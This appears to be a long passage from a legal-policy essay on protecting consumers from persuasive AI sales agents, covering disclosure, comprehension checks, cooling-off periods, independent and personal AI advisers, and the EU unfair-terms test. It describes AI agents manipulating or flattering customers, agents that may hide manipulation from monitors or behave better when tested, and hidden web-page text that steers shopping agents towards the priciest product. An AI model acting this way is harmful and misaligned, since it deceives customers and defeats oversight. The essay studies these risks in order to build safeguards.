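One reading of the evidence is that people learned something and changed their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and much of what the models did fits that description. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as one that was trying to persuade. An AI told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument did much worse. Some of the change in political views lasted for months, which would be surprising if participants had only been humouring the researchers. Most of the people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning that the recommendation was sponsored.

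On the other reading, the models undermined people's choices without their noticing. People can evaluate reasons only if they can tell which are true, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had almost no way to do so. The book buyers heard an enthusiastic case for one title and a half-hearted one for the rest, and most took this for impartial advice. They could reject the reasons the chatbot gave, but they couldn't make up for the ones it left out.

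People can be pleased with a conversation that misled them, so a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI agent treated her fairly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that a participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially move belief in both directions. Participants whose AI argued for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose AI argued against it.

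The same experiments suggest a better test, which is whether people would have reached the same conclusion if they had known the facts. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, so many of those participants apparently would not have. For a purchase, the test would be whether the customer would have chosen the same product after an accurate and equally full account of the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues came close to this test when they revealed the sponsorship, but they told participants only which books the chatbot had promoted. Without fair descriptions of the other books, participants still had little reason to prefer one of them.

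By this test, how an agent changes a customer's mind matters more than how much it changes it. An agent that gives her true and balanced information has helped her to choose, even if she changes her mind completely. A false claim wrongs her however little it shifts her view, and a small shift may tip a close decision. A court could never be sure what the insurance customer would have done after a fairer conversation, but it could at least check the transcript to see whether the agent had described the £40 policy as fully as the £65 one.

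## Helping the person decide: warnings, comprehension checks and time to withdraw

A court reads a transcript only after the customer has bought the policy and sued. Other safeguards are meant to help her while she is still deciding, or to let her change her mind soon afterwards.

### Warnings and disclosure

Lenders must state their interest rates, online shops must publish their terms, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Marotta-Wurgler points out in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012) that such rules work only if people read the disclosures and reading them affects their decisions.

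Hardly anyone reads contract terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because comparing shops online is so easy, Bakos and colleagues think the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, not of finding them.

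The study tested a common argument against regulating terms, which is that a few careful readers protect everyone in a competitive market because sellers with bad terms lose those readers to rivals. But if one shopper in 1,000 reads the terms and leaves, a seller with 100,000 shoppers loses 100 of them, and a harsh clause may easily earn more from the rest than those 100 would have spent. AI agents could weaken this protection further by recognising careful readers and offering better terms only to them.

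*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that compulsory disclosure fails to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harms those it is supposed to help. Introducing the pair's later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". One difficulty is the number of disclosures. Bubb's *TMI?* describes a passage in the book about a person who tries to read them all and has to pause the television during a commercial to catch the fine print.

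A reviewer in The Regulatory Review objected that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another essay there agreed that disclosure mostly fails, but blamed governments for using it as a "fig leaf" instead of regulating markets properly. The reviewer seems right about short disclosures that bear directly on a decision. In the experiments on persuasion, an AI label made no difference, but people who saw the chatbot's instructions changed their views only about half as much. "This policy does not cover gradual leaks" is also short and would matter a great deal to a customer with old pipes.

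An AI agent could tell each customer the one fact that matters most to her, so a firm that uses one has less excuse for hiding that fact in sixty pages of terms. But the agent could also play the fact down. For example, an insurer's agent could state that a policy excludes leaks, in exactly the words a regulator required, and then add that most customers never need cover for them. A rule about what an agent must disclose therefore does little unless it also covers what else the agent says about the disclosure.

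### Checking that people understand

Under *Montgomery*, a doctor has to talk with the patient to make sure she has the information she needs. One way to check is teach-back. The doctor explains the treatment, asks the patient to repeat it in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, suggests asking "can you tell me in your own words" what the procedure involves, what its risks are and what might happen without treatment. AHRQ words its model questions as a test of how well the doctor explained the treatment, which may make patients less embarrassed about getting something wrong.

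Such checks have plenty to correct, because many people who consent to medical trials misunderstand part of what they agreed to. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had joined trials or enrolled their children. About 76 percent understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52 percent understood that chance decided which treatment each participant got (randomisation). Only 55 percent could name at least one risk. These figures had not improved in 30 years.

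People also overestimate how much they have understood. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke trial, then asked them 14 questions to answer from memory.

| Form | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 65.7% |
| Simplified, 14 pages | 79.3% |
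| Summary, 3 pages | 69.3% |

Across the three groups, 95 percent felt well or very well informed. A firm that only asks customers whether they understand will therefore nearly always hear yes. The result for the summary also suggests that cutting a document too far removes things people need to know.

Teach-back seems to help, although few studies have tested it for consent. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which all three interventions that used teach-back or a test with feedback improved comprehension. Staff often skip it. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 35 percent of research staff said they used it. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that staff did not confirm understanding in nearly 83 percent.

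### What happens when people fail the check

Demonstrably informed consent, a stricter standard than contract law's, would require the party seeking consent to show that the other person understood the important terms. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested what this might involve by asking 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and took a six-question quiz, which required five correct answers to pass.

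With plain text, 17.4 percent passed, and the median time spent on the policy was 10 seconds. The most successful design added a slide show repeating the main points, and 41.7 percent of that group passed first time. But the improvement over plain text was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

In three of the groups, parents could consent whatever their score. Those who failed the quiz agreed to the policy at almost the same rate as those who passed (97.3 and 96.9 percent). In the other three groups, parents who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz, and could not consent if they failed again. Two-thirds of the 113 parents who retook it improved their scores, but only 29 passed. In total, 67 of the 151 parents in these groups passed, so the rule stopped the other 56 percent from consenting.

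This is a serious drawback if the rule applies to everything people buy. In the group that had to read the policy in sections with added explanations, 44 percent called it a burden, compared with 17 percent of those who saw plain text. None of the parents had a child who needed the app, and parents with more at stake might have tried harder. Still, a compulsory check makes most sense for a few important terms in large or risky deals, such as a clause that pledges someone's home as security.

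### AI that helps patients understand

AI could make such checks much easier to offer, because it can explain something repeatedly without keeping other patients waiting. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent, including randomised trials in which patients talked to a chatbot. In one trial, patients about to have their heart arteries examined understood the risks significantly better if they put their questions to GPT-3 than if they had the usual conversation with a doctor. In another, men considering a vasectomy used ChatGPT before their appointment. Their consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the other men, and clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7.

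The vasectomy result is weaker evidence because it relied on the clinicians' impressions of what the men understood. All of these studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer models probably explain things better and make fewer errors, but they are also better at persuading people.

Simplifying consent forms is less certain to help. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 simplified forms from 15 American medical centres, lowering their reading level from a university student's to a 14-year-old's. But in a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a language model had edited them. Koliou and colleagues found no study showing that patients understood AI-simplified forms better. The 14-page form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial shows that careful simplification can help, but people wrote that form, not an AI.

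People may also want a human to take part even when they accept the AI's explanation. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised British study in which participants judged an imagined conversation about consent to surgery. When the researchers attributed the conversation to an AI, 87.6 percent of participants thought the consent was valid, but only 59.5 percent were satisfied. More than 93 percent were satisfied when the researchers attributed the same conversation to a doctor.

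These trials show that AI can narrow an information gap, but hospitals generally want their patients to understand. An insurer's agent that earns more from confused customers could run a comprehension check that asks only easy questions. In Ma and colleagues' quiz, 78 percent of parents got the easiest question right at the first attempt and 32 percent got the hardest. The agent could also coach a customer until she repeated the right words, and the insurer could then use her answers against her in court. A regulator could reduce both problems by writing the questions itself and testing a sample of customers a week later.

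Even an honest comprehension check would miss some manipulation, because the customer with old pipes may correctly answer that leaks are rare and still be far too frightened of them.

### Time to change one's mind

A cooling-off period is a fixed time in which a person may cancel an agreement without giving a reason. The EU gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or at home. For goods, the period begins on delivery. It can last up to a year longer if the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw. Since June 2026, firms that sell online have had to provide a button or similar function for withdrawing.

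In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel most door-to-door sales of $25 or more. It doesn't cover cars bought at a dealer's premises, or sales made entirely online or by phone, which include most purchases from an AI agent.

The EU right to withdraw does not cover goods that the seller has made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalised. An agent trained to reduce returns might learn to suggest engraving a watch, which would cost the shop little and remove the buyer's right to send it back.

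American buyers seem to rarely use their right to cancel. In 2014 the law professor Jeff Sovern reported that few customers cancelled, according to the businesses he surveyed. This could be because customers are happy with what they bought, because they have forgotten about the right, or because sellers behave better when buyers can cancel. Online shoppers do return a lot of clothes, but they can easily tell when a coat doesn't fit, whereas someone whom an agent has skilfully persuaded may see nothing wrong with the agreement.

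Waiting could still help her if the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, roughly 40 percent of the AI's effect remained after a month. If the effect faded by the same proportion each day, about 91 percent would remain after three days and 65 percent after 14 days.

To apply this to a purchase, suppose that cover for leaks is worth £15 a month to the insurance customer, that the agent's stories raise this to £30, and that she pays an extra £25 a month for it. After three days, the cover would still be worth about £28.70 to her, so she would keep it. After 14 days, it would be worth about £24.80, or 20p less than she pays, which is unlikely to be enough to make her fill in a cancellation form. These figures are only illustrative, since the effect of persuasion on opinions about policy issues may fade at a different rate from its effect on wanting a product.

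A longer withdrawal period would help more, but sellers would wait longer to know whether a sale was final. The delay could instead come before the purchase. Since 2023, British rules have made people who are new to a cryptocurrency firm wait 24 hours before they can invest. A stronger version would cancel the deal unless the buyer confirmed it after the wait, so the seller would no longer benefit if the buyer forgot about it. The buyer who needs a car by Monday would need some way to waive the delay, but a persuasive agent might talk other buyers into waiving it too.

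### Limits on how much an agent says, and when

A cooling-off period is much less useful if the agent can keep talking to the person. In the insurance example, one more story on day 13 about a collapsed ceiling could undo the effect of two weeks' reflection. Withdrawal rights don't generally stop sellers from contacting buyers during this period.

Lawmakers have restricted contact of this kind in other settings. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the US Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred lawyers from sending targeted letters to accident victims and their families for 30 days after the accident. American debt collectors are presumed to have broken the rules if they call someone more than seven times in a week about the same debt.

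A similar rule for AI agents could forbid a seller's agent from contacting the buyer about the purchase during the cooling-off period, except to deliver the product or answer her questions. If she asked to cancel, the agent would have to cancel without arguing. The rule is harder to apply when a buyer asks whether she should keep the policy, because her question gives the agent a chance to sell it to her again. The rule could let the agent state what the policy covers and costs but not recommend it.

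The rule would be harder to apply to a general assistant. Someone who bought a Meta device through Muse may talk to Muse every day about her calendar and email, so a complete ban on contact would take away her assistant for two weeks. A ban on discussing the purchase would be more practical, but a regulator would have to read private conversations to enforce it.

Another option is to limit how much an agent says and how fast. The experiments on persuasion suggest that a cap may have to be tight to work, but a tight cap would also hamper an agent that was patiently explaining a pension. It might be better to cap only sales talk that the customer hasn't asked for. Even then, an agent limited to a dozen claims could choose the ones most likely to persuade her.

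### Tools that flag manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested DISARM, a tool that points out manipulation during a conversation. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, such as one in favour of risky investments. With DISARM, a notice after the third reply warned participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used an emotional, cognitive or social tactic. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

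Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. This is a much larger reduction than Salvi and colleagues got from labelling sponsored books, perhaps because DISARM explained what the chatbot was doing and why. Participants benefited even though fewer than 5 percent of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives.

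The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its tags directly from that plan, an advantage it would lack in practice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task agreed with them barely more often than expected by chance. The experiment therefore shows that accurate warnings can help, but not that anyone can yet produce them for a seller's agent that hides its plans.

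It also didn't include an honest chatbot. The notice alone may have made participants distrust everything the chatbot said, in which case the tool could put people off good advice too. Mistaken flags would make this worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but flags 5 percent of honest replies. It would correctly flag 90 replies and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15 percent of its warnings would be right, and users would probably soon learn to ignore them.

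A law could give an independent monitor access to an agent's plans and instructions, similar to the access DISARM had. This would help most against firms that tell their agents to manipulate people. But an agent that had learned from sales data to manipulate customers might not mention the manipulation in its plans.

None of these safeguards does much about gaps in bargaining power.

| Safeguard | Gap it addresses | How it can fail |
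|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information | People don't read it, or the agent plays it down |
| Comprehension check | Information | The firm asks easy questions or coaches the answers |
| Cooling-off period | Persuasion and information | The buyer stays persuaded or never gets round to cancelling |
| Ban on contact | Persuasion | The firm reaches the buyer through another product |
| Cap on length and speed | Persuasion | A loose cap changes little, and a tight one blocks useful explanations |
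| Manipulation flags | Persuasion | The tool misses tactics or flags honest replies |

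## Independent advisers, personal AI agents and duties of loyalty

Warnings, comprehension checks and withdrawal rights all leave the person to rely on her own judgement. Courts can also expect an independent adviser to explain the deal before she signs, so that she can draw on someone else's judgement too. Personal AI agents could make such advice cheap enough for everyday purchases, provided that they serve the people who use them and that merchants will deal with them.

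### What a solicitor must explain

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company. Seven of the wives were trying to stop banks from enforcing the mortgages, and said they had signed under their husbands' undue influence. The eighth was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

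The banks had pressured nobody. Lord Nicholls still held that a bank must take precautions whenever one person guarantees another's debts and their relationship is not commercial. Usually the bank asks for a letter from a solicitor confirming that he has advised the wife. Before writing it, the solicitor should meet her without her husband and, in plain language, do at least four things:

- explain the documents and what could happen if she signs, including losing her home and going bankrupt
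- explain how serious the risk is, given the size and terms of the loan, the bank's freedom to lend more without asking her, and any other assets the couple could use to repay it
- tell her that the decision is hers alone
- check whether she wants to go ahead, or would rather have him negotiate with the bank, for example for a limit on her liability.

The bank must ask the wife directly which solicitor she wants, send that solicitor the husband's financial details, and pass on any suspicion that the husband has misled her. The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the deal, since an adult may take an unwise risk for her own reasons. He should refuse to act only if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong. If the solicitor advises her badly, the bank can normally still enforce the mortgage, and her claim is against him.

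The bank's duty does not depend on what it knew about the marriage, because Lord Nicholls wanted a test that banks could apply easily. A similar rule for AI agents would help customers, because they would not have to prove what a firm knew. A rule modelled on *Etridge* could require independent advice whenever an agent sells certain risky products, such as loans secured on a home.

Such a rule would only be as good as the advice. The wives' lawyers argued that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals.

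### When good advice is not enough

In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a High Court of Australia case, a woman ignored excellent legal advice about a prenuptial agreement her fiancé wanted her to sign. Ms Thorne, aged 36 and with no substantial assets, had met Mr Kennedy online (both names are pseudonyms) and moved to Australia to marry him. He was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. Ten days before the wedding, he took her to an independent solicitor and waited in the car while she learned what the agreement said. He had already told her that there would be no wedding unless she signed. Her family had flown in and her dress was ready.

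Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later and had no children, she would get a single payment of $50,000. The solicitor told her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood her to say that it was the worst agreement she had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. Some weeks later she signed a second, nearly identical agreement, again against the solicitor's advice. The couple separated in 2011.

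All seven judges of the High Court of Australia set the agreements aside for unconscionable conduct, and five of them also found undue influence. The trial judge had found that if the relationship ended, Ms Thorne would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". She knew what the solicitor thought of the agreement but believed she had no choice. The High Court majority added that signing an agreement that a person knows is grossly unreasonable can itself be a sign of undue influence.

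*Reconsidering Independent Advice* (Maher and Puttick, 2020) distinguishes advice meant to make sure that a decision is informed from advice meant to free the person from someone's influence. Good advice usually gives people the information they lack, but it may not make them any less dependent on the person influencing them. The banks in *Etridge* only had to make sure that the wife was informed, because the pressure came from someone other than the banks. Mr Kennedy had created the pressure himself, so the court asked whether Ms Thorne was in fact free of it.

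A firm whose own agent has won a customer's trust is more like Mr Kennedy than the banks. Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI companion every evening and decides to sign his savings over to the company that makes it. A solicitor could explain what he would lose, and he might sign anyway because he is afraid of losing the companion. In that case, the solicitor's letter should not be enough to rebut a presumption of undue influence.

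Maher and Puttick also discuss the worry that *Thorne* creates a perverse incentive. Someone whose lawyer strongly advises her against a deal could sign it, enjoy the benefits and later use the advice to get out of it. The risk seems small, because the trial judge relied on six circumstances, including Ms Thorne's immigration status and her reliance on Mr Kennedy "for all things". A confident buyer who ignored her lawyer because she liked the deal could not point to any of these.

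### Who could advise on an agent's terms

A solicitor can explain a bank guarantee fairly quickly because most guarantees carry the same few dangers. A far more capable agent could write terms whose dangers no solicitor has seen before, but a human adviser may still help. In the earlier example, an agent filled a contract with ten terms that it knew one customer would misjudge. A solicitor who misjudges one term in 1,000, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the customer's, would have a 99 percent chance of judging all ten correctly (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). But if the agent expected a solicitor to read the contract, it could look for terms that solicitors misjudge too.

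The solicitor also hasn't sat through the sales conversation. Lord Nicholls quoted an older judgment under which advice must be "removed entirely from the suspected atmosphere". Even a friend who reads contracts no better than the customer could provide that distance, and might ask why she suddenly wants cover for leaks.

Hardly anyone would pay a solicitor to check a sixty-page insurance policy that costs £40. Van Loo points out in *Consumer Agents* that AI agents make help practical even for saving a few dollars on groceries, which would never justify hiring a person. A personal agent could read the whole policy in seconds and might be as capable as the insurer's agent, but the customer would then depend on an AI whose work she can't fully check.

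This leads to a regress:

1. She cannot judge the deal herself, because the insurer's agent is far more capable than she is.
2. She therefore needs an adviser about as capable as that agent.
3. But she cannot judge the advice of so capable an adviser either.
4. If she asks a second adviser to check the first, she has the same problem with the second.

Part of the regress is easy to stop, because checking a warning can be much easier than finding the problem. If her agent searches the sixty-page policy and warns her that clause 41 excludes gradual leaks, she can read that clause herself. But if it reports that the policy is fine, she can't tell whether it has missed something or whether its developer has an arrangement with the insurer.

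A person who cannot judge the advice she gets may need only good evidence about the adviser. Patients who cannot judge a surgeon's work rely on qualifying examinations, professional rules and the threat of lawsuits, none of which requires them to understand surgery. The regress objection, that she would need a second adviser to check the first and so on, assumes that she must be able to judge the advice herself.

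Testing AI advisers in advance could supply some of this evidence. A regulator could hide harmful terms in practice contracts and count how many an adviser finds. If the adviser found all of 3,000 hidden terms, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the adviser misses fewer than about one in 1,000 terms of that kind. But a seller's agent may invent a kind of harmful term that the regulator never thought of. The developer may also update the adviser after the test, or the adviser may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

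Using separate developers would reduce the risk that the adviser and the seller's agent share blind spots or are paid by the same party. It would also make second opinions more useful. Suppose two advisers each miss 5 percent of harmful terms. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 percent of harmful terms will get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If four-fifths of each adviser's misses come from a shared flaw, about 4 percent will get past both, so the second opinion adds little. Separation costs money, though. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords let one solicitor advise both husband and wife, partly to save them the expense of a second, but the solicitor had to stop acting for the wife if a real risk of conflict appeared.

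Liability, which worked well in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets, would give the developer a reason to find the agent's mistakes. *Etridge* also offers a sensible way to divide responsibility. The seller could normally rely on the buyer having had advice, and a buyer whose agent had advised her badly would sue the agent's developer. But the House of Lords held that a bank could not rely on the wife having had advice if it knew, or ought to have realised, that the advice was not proper. If a seller's agent can see that the buyer's agent is misreading a contract, that should be a reason to apply the same exception.

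None of these measures removes the regress completely, since a regulator that tests very capable agents will probably need AI to design the tests. But they move the problem from millions of customers to a few institutions, which can demand records, compare thousands of deals and hire specialists.

### How people use AI advice

People may not use a good adviser well. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game offered a different kind of AI help, and the order varied at random:

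- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move for the player.

Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, with instructions that made it better at the game than human players. Players could choose not to use it on any turn.

Players liked the adviser best (44 percent), while 19 percent preferred the delegate. But groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had the delegate. The AI's proposals would have created more value than the players' own in every condition, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or rejected them. The delegate also raised the gains of people who were not using it by 21.6 percent, because it proposed better trades.

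Keeping the final say can therefore reduce the gains from trade. This is a problem for consent, because a player who approves each trade has agreed to it in a way that a player who delegates has not. But the experiment measured the group's combined gains, and the evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive. The game also had no seller trying to exploit the players and no developer with a stake in the result. In a real purchase, a customer's veto might make her miss some good deals but protect her from a disloyal agent. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the agent acts on its own but the user has a short time to stop it.

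An adviser can also fail by telling people what they want to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how much this affects choices. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, predicting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

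The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. It still drew people away from their initial leanings. Compared with deciding alone, using the chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

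The more sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices less, but those choices were not significantly more extreme than the choices of people who decided alone. Participants also found this chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that developers may not profit from making their agents much more flattering.

These results count against the fear that a flattering adviser is worse than none. However, the chatbot was not selling anything, and nobody's home or marriage depended on the answer. Ms Thorne's solicitor was valuable because she was willing to say plainly that her client should not sign. An adviser that gave Ms Thorne more reasons for signing than against would have served her badly, even if it had pleased her.

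### Duties of loyalty

When clients cannot check an adviser, the law usually makes that adviser a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put another person's interests before their own. Fiduciaries such as trustees and solicitors must avoid conflicts of interest and must not profit from their position without permission. If they do, courts can generally make them hand over the profit even when the client has lost nothing. This remedy would suit personal AI agents because a household that overpays by 2 percent would struggle to prove its loss, while a secret commission appears in the developer's accounts.

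Van Loo argues that American consumer law has neglected such helpers since the 1930s. In that decade, Congress supported workers by protecting unions and gave investors advisers with special duties, but it protected consumers mainly by policing sellers. He wants lawmakers to remove the obstacles that keep agents from helping consumers, and then make sure those agents are loyal. Existing consumer law holds agents to no higher standard than sellers. Van Loo thinks some agents may need a higher one, such as a fiduciary duty, because people may trust them too much or be unable to judge how well they perform. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, which supports his concern.

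One objection is that a developer also serves people other than the user. Its directors answer to shareholders, and it may earn money from advertisers, merchants and its own products. Meta, for example, sells a device through Muse. The conflict can be large even when the user pays. A personal agent at $20 a month earns its developer $240 a year from the subscription. If merchants paid a 1.2 percent commission on the $20,000 a year that the household in the earlier example spends through its agent, the developer would earn another $240.

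Law firms exist to make money, but their solicitors still owe duties to clients. A developer could likewise profit from subscriptions and still be loyal when its agent recommends a product. The profit motive is a much stronger objection when the developer also sells advertising or competing products, because almost every recommendation could then involve a conflict of interest. For such companies, a ban on taking commissions from sellers, or on recommending their own products, would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

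A client can usually consent to a fiduciary's conflict of interest if the fiduciary fully discloses it. The developer of a personal AI agent could therefore mention commissions in its terms of service and claim that every user had agreed to them. Hardly anyone reads such terms, so a duty of loyalty that users could waive this way would protect few of them.

European consumer law would need a different kind of change. Its test for unfair commercial practices would have to cover those that mislead a consumer's AI agent. The test often asks how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and it assumes that this consumer is human. Personal agents could make long compulsory disclosures useful again because they can read them all, but they have weaknesses that people lack. For example, a shop could hide text on a web page that instructs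 visiting agents to choose the most expensive product. Human shoppers would not see the text, so a court that considered only its effect on people might find nothing unfair.

### Whether merchants can shut personal agents out

Even a loyal agent cannot help its user shop at a store that blocks it. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In 2025, Perplexity released its Comet browser with an optional assistant that could shop there anyway. The assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it.

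Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant, Comet, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The federal law at issue punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the shopper was using Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions but never contact Amazon's. The court also thought that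 a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals court had decided only whether to ban Perplexity's assistant while the case went on, so Amazon could still win.

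The decision also leaves merchants other ways to exclude agents. It might not protect an agent that logs in from its developer's servers instead of the shopper's computer. It did not require Amazon to admit any agent, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. A shopper who needs an adviser to understand those terms could therefore lose the right to bring one by accepting them.

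Merchants have legitimate reasons to control agents. The district judge had found strong evidence that private information from customers' accounts reached Perplexity's servers, and a careless agent could place orders its user never wanted. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help with both problems. But merchants could then block those agents or offer them worse prices, much as players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment offered less to opponents labelled as AI. A better rule would let merchants require identification and reasonable security, but forbid them from excluding an agent for comparing prices or bargaining well.

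Van Loo describes laws that already support third parties that help consumers. California requires businesses to give consumers their data in a form they can transfer to other companies. Federal law requires credit card companies to investigate disputed charges, and the card companies may withhold payment from the merchant in the meantime. A card company can therefore supply advice as well as bargaining power, which a personal agent alone may lack.

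When a customer challenges a contract, courts could also count it against the merchant if it shut out the customer's AI agent. The absence of outside advisers was one of the signs of excessive persuasion in *Odorizzi*. A firm causes that absence itself if it uses a persuasive agent to sell a pension and refuses to let the customer's own agent see the terms. This approach could help someone who had lost her savings, but it would do little for a shopper who had overpaid by 80 cents and who needs her agent to have access to the shop before she buys.

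## Protections that consent cannot waive

Ms Thorne had excellent advice and signed the agreement anyway. Some protections would still help a person in her position, because courts apply them to the terms of an agreement regardless of why the person accepted them. A persuasive AI agent can talk a customer out of her doubts, but her consent would not remove these protections.

### The EU's test for unfair terms

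The main example in the European Union is *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993), which covers terms that a business and a consumer have not individually negotiated. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without the term.

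The preamble to the European Union's directive tells courts to consider the two sides' bargaining strength and whether the consumer had an inducement to agree. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as a disproportionately high charge for breaking the contract, or a right for the seller to change the terms without a valid reason. A court considers the consumer's agreement as one of the circumstances, but can still find a term unfair when the consumer agreed to it.

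Courts cannot use this test to review the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is plain. The test would therefore not help a European buyer who paid too much for a car because of a skilled agent. It probably would not help the insurance customer with old pipes either, because the exclusion for gradual leaks helps define what her policy covers. The directive lets member states allow their courts to review prices too.

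AI agents could also let terms escape the test. A term drafted in advance always counts as not negotiated, but an agent can write terms during the conversation, and the firm may say the customer helped shape them. It has to prove this only for standard terms. The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* warns that terms negotiated by a consumer's own AI assistant could also escape review, and suggests letting courts review them anyway. British law already applies its version of the test to negotiated terms.

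### Fixed rights and unclear wording

Other European rules give consumers rights that no contract can take away. A shop is liable for defects that appear in new goods within two years, and buyers cannot waive this protection in advance. If a contract is closely connected with the EU, a business also cannot avoid the directive on unfair terms by choosing the law of a country outside the EU.

These rights do not depend on how much the consumer knows. The European Law Institute notes that, according to the EU's highest court, gaining expertise does not stop someone from being a consumer. The Institute would apply the same principle to people with capable personal agents, so a seller would still have to provide the required information even if the buyer's agent could have found it.

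When the meaning of a written term is in doubt, courts must choose the reading that most favours the consumer. Suppose a pipe drips for a day and then bursts. If the insurance policy excludes "gradual leaks" and a court finds the phrase unclear, the insurer must pay. This rule will probably matter less as agents improve, because a capable agent can write harmful terms that are clear. The rule doesn't apply when a consumer organisation asks a court to stop firms from using a term, because reading an ambiguous term in consumers' favour could allow firms to keep using it.

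### Why medical research needs more than consent

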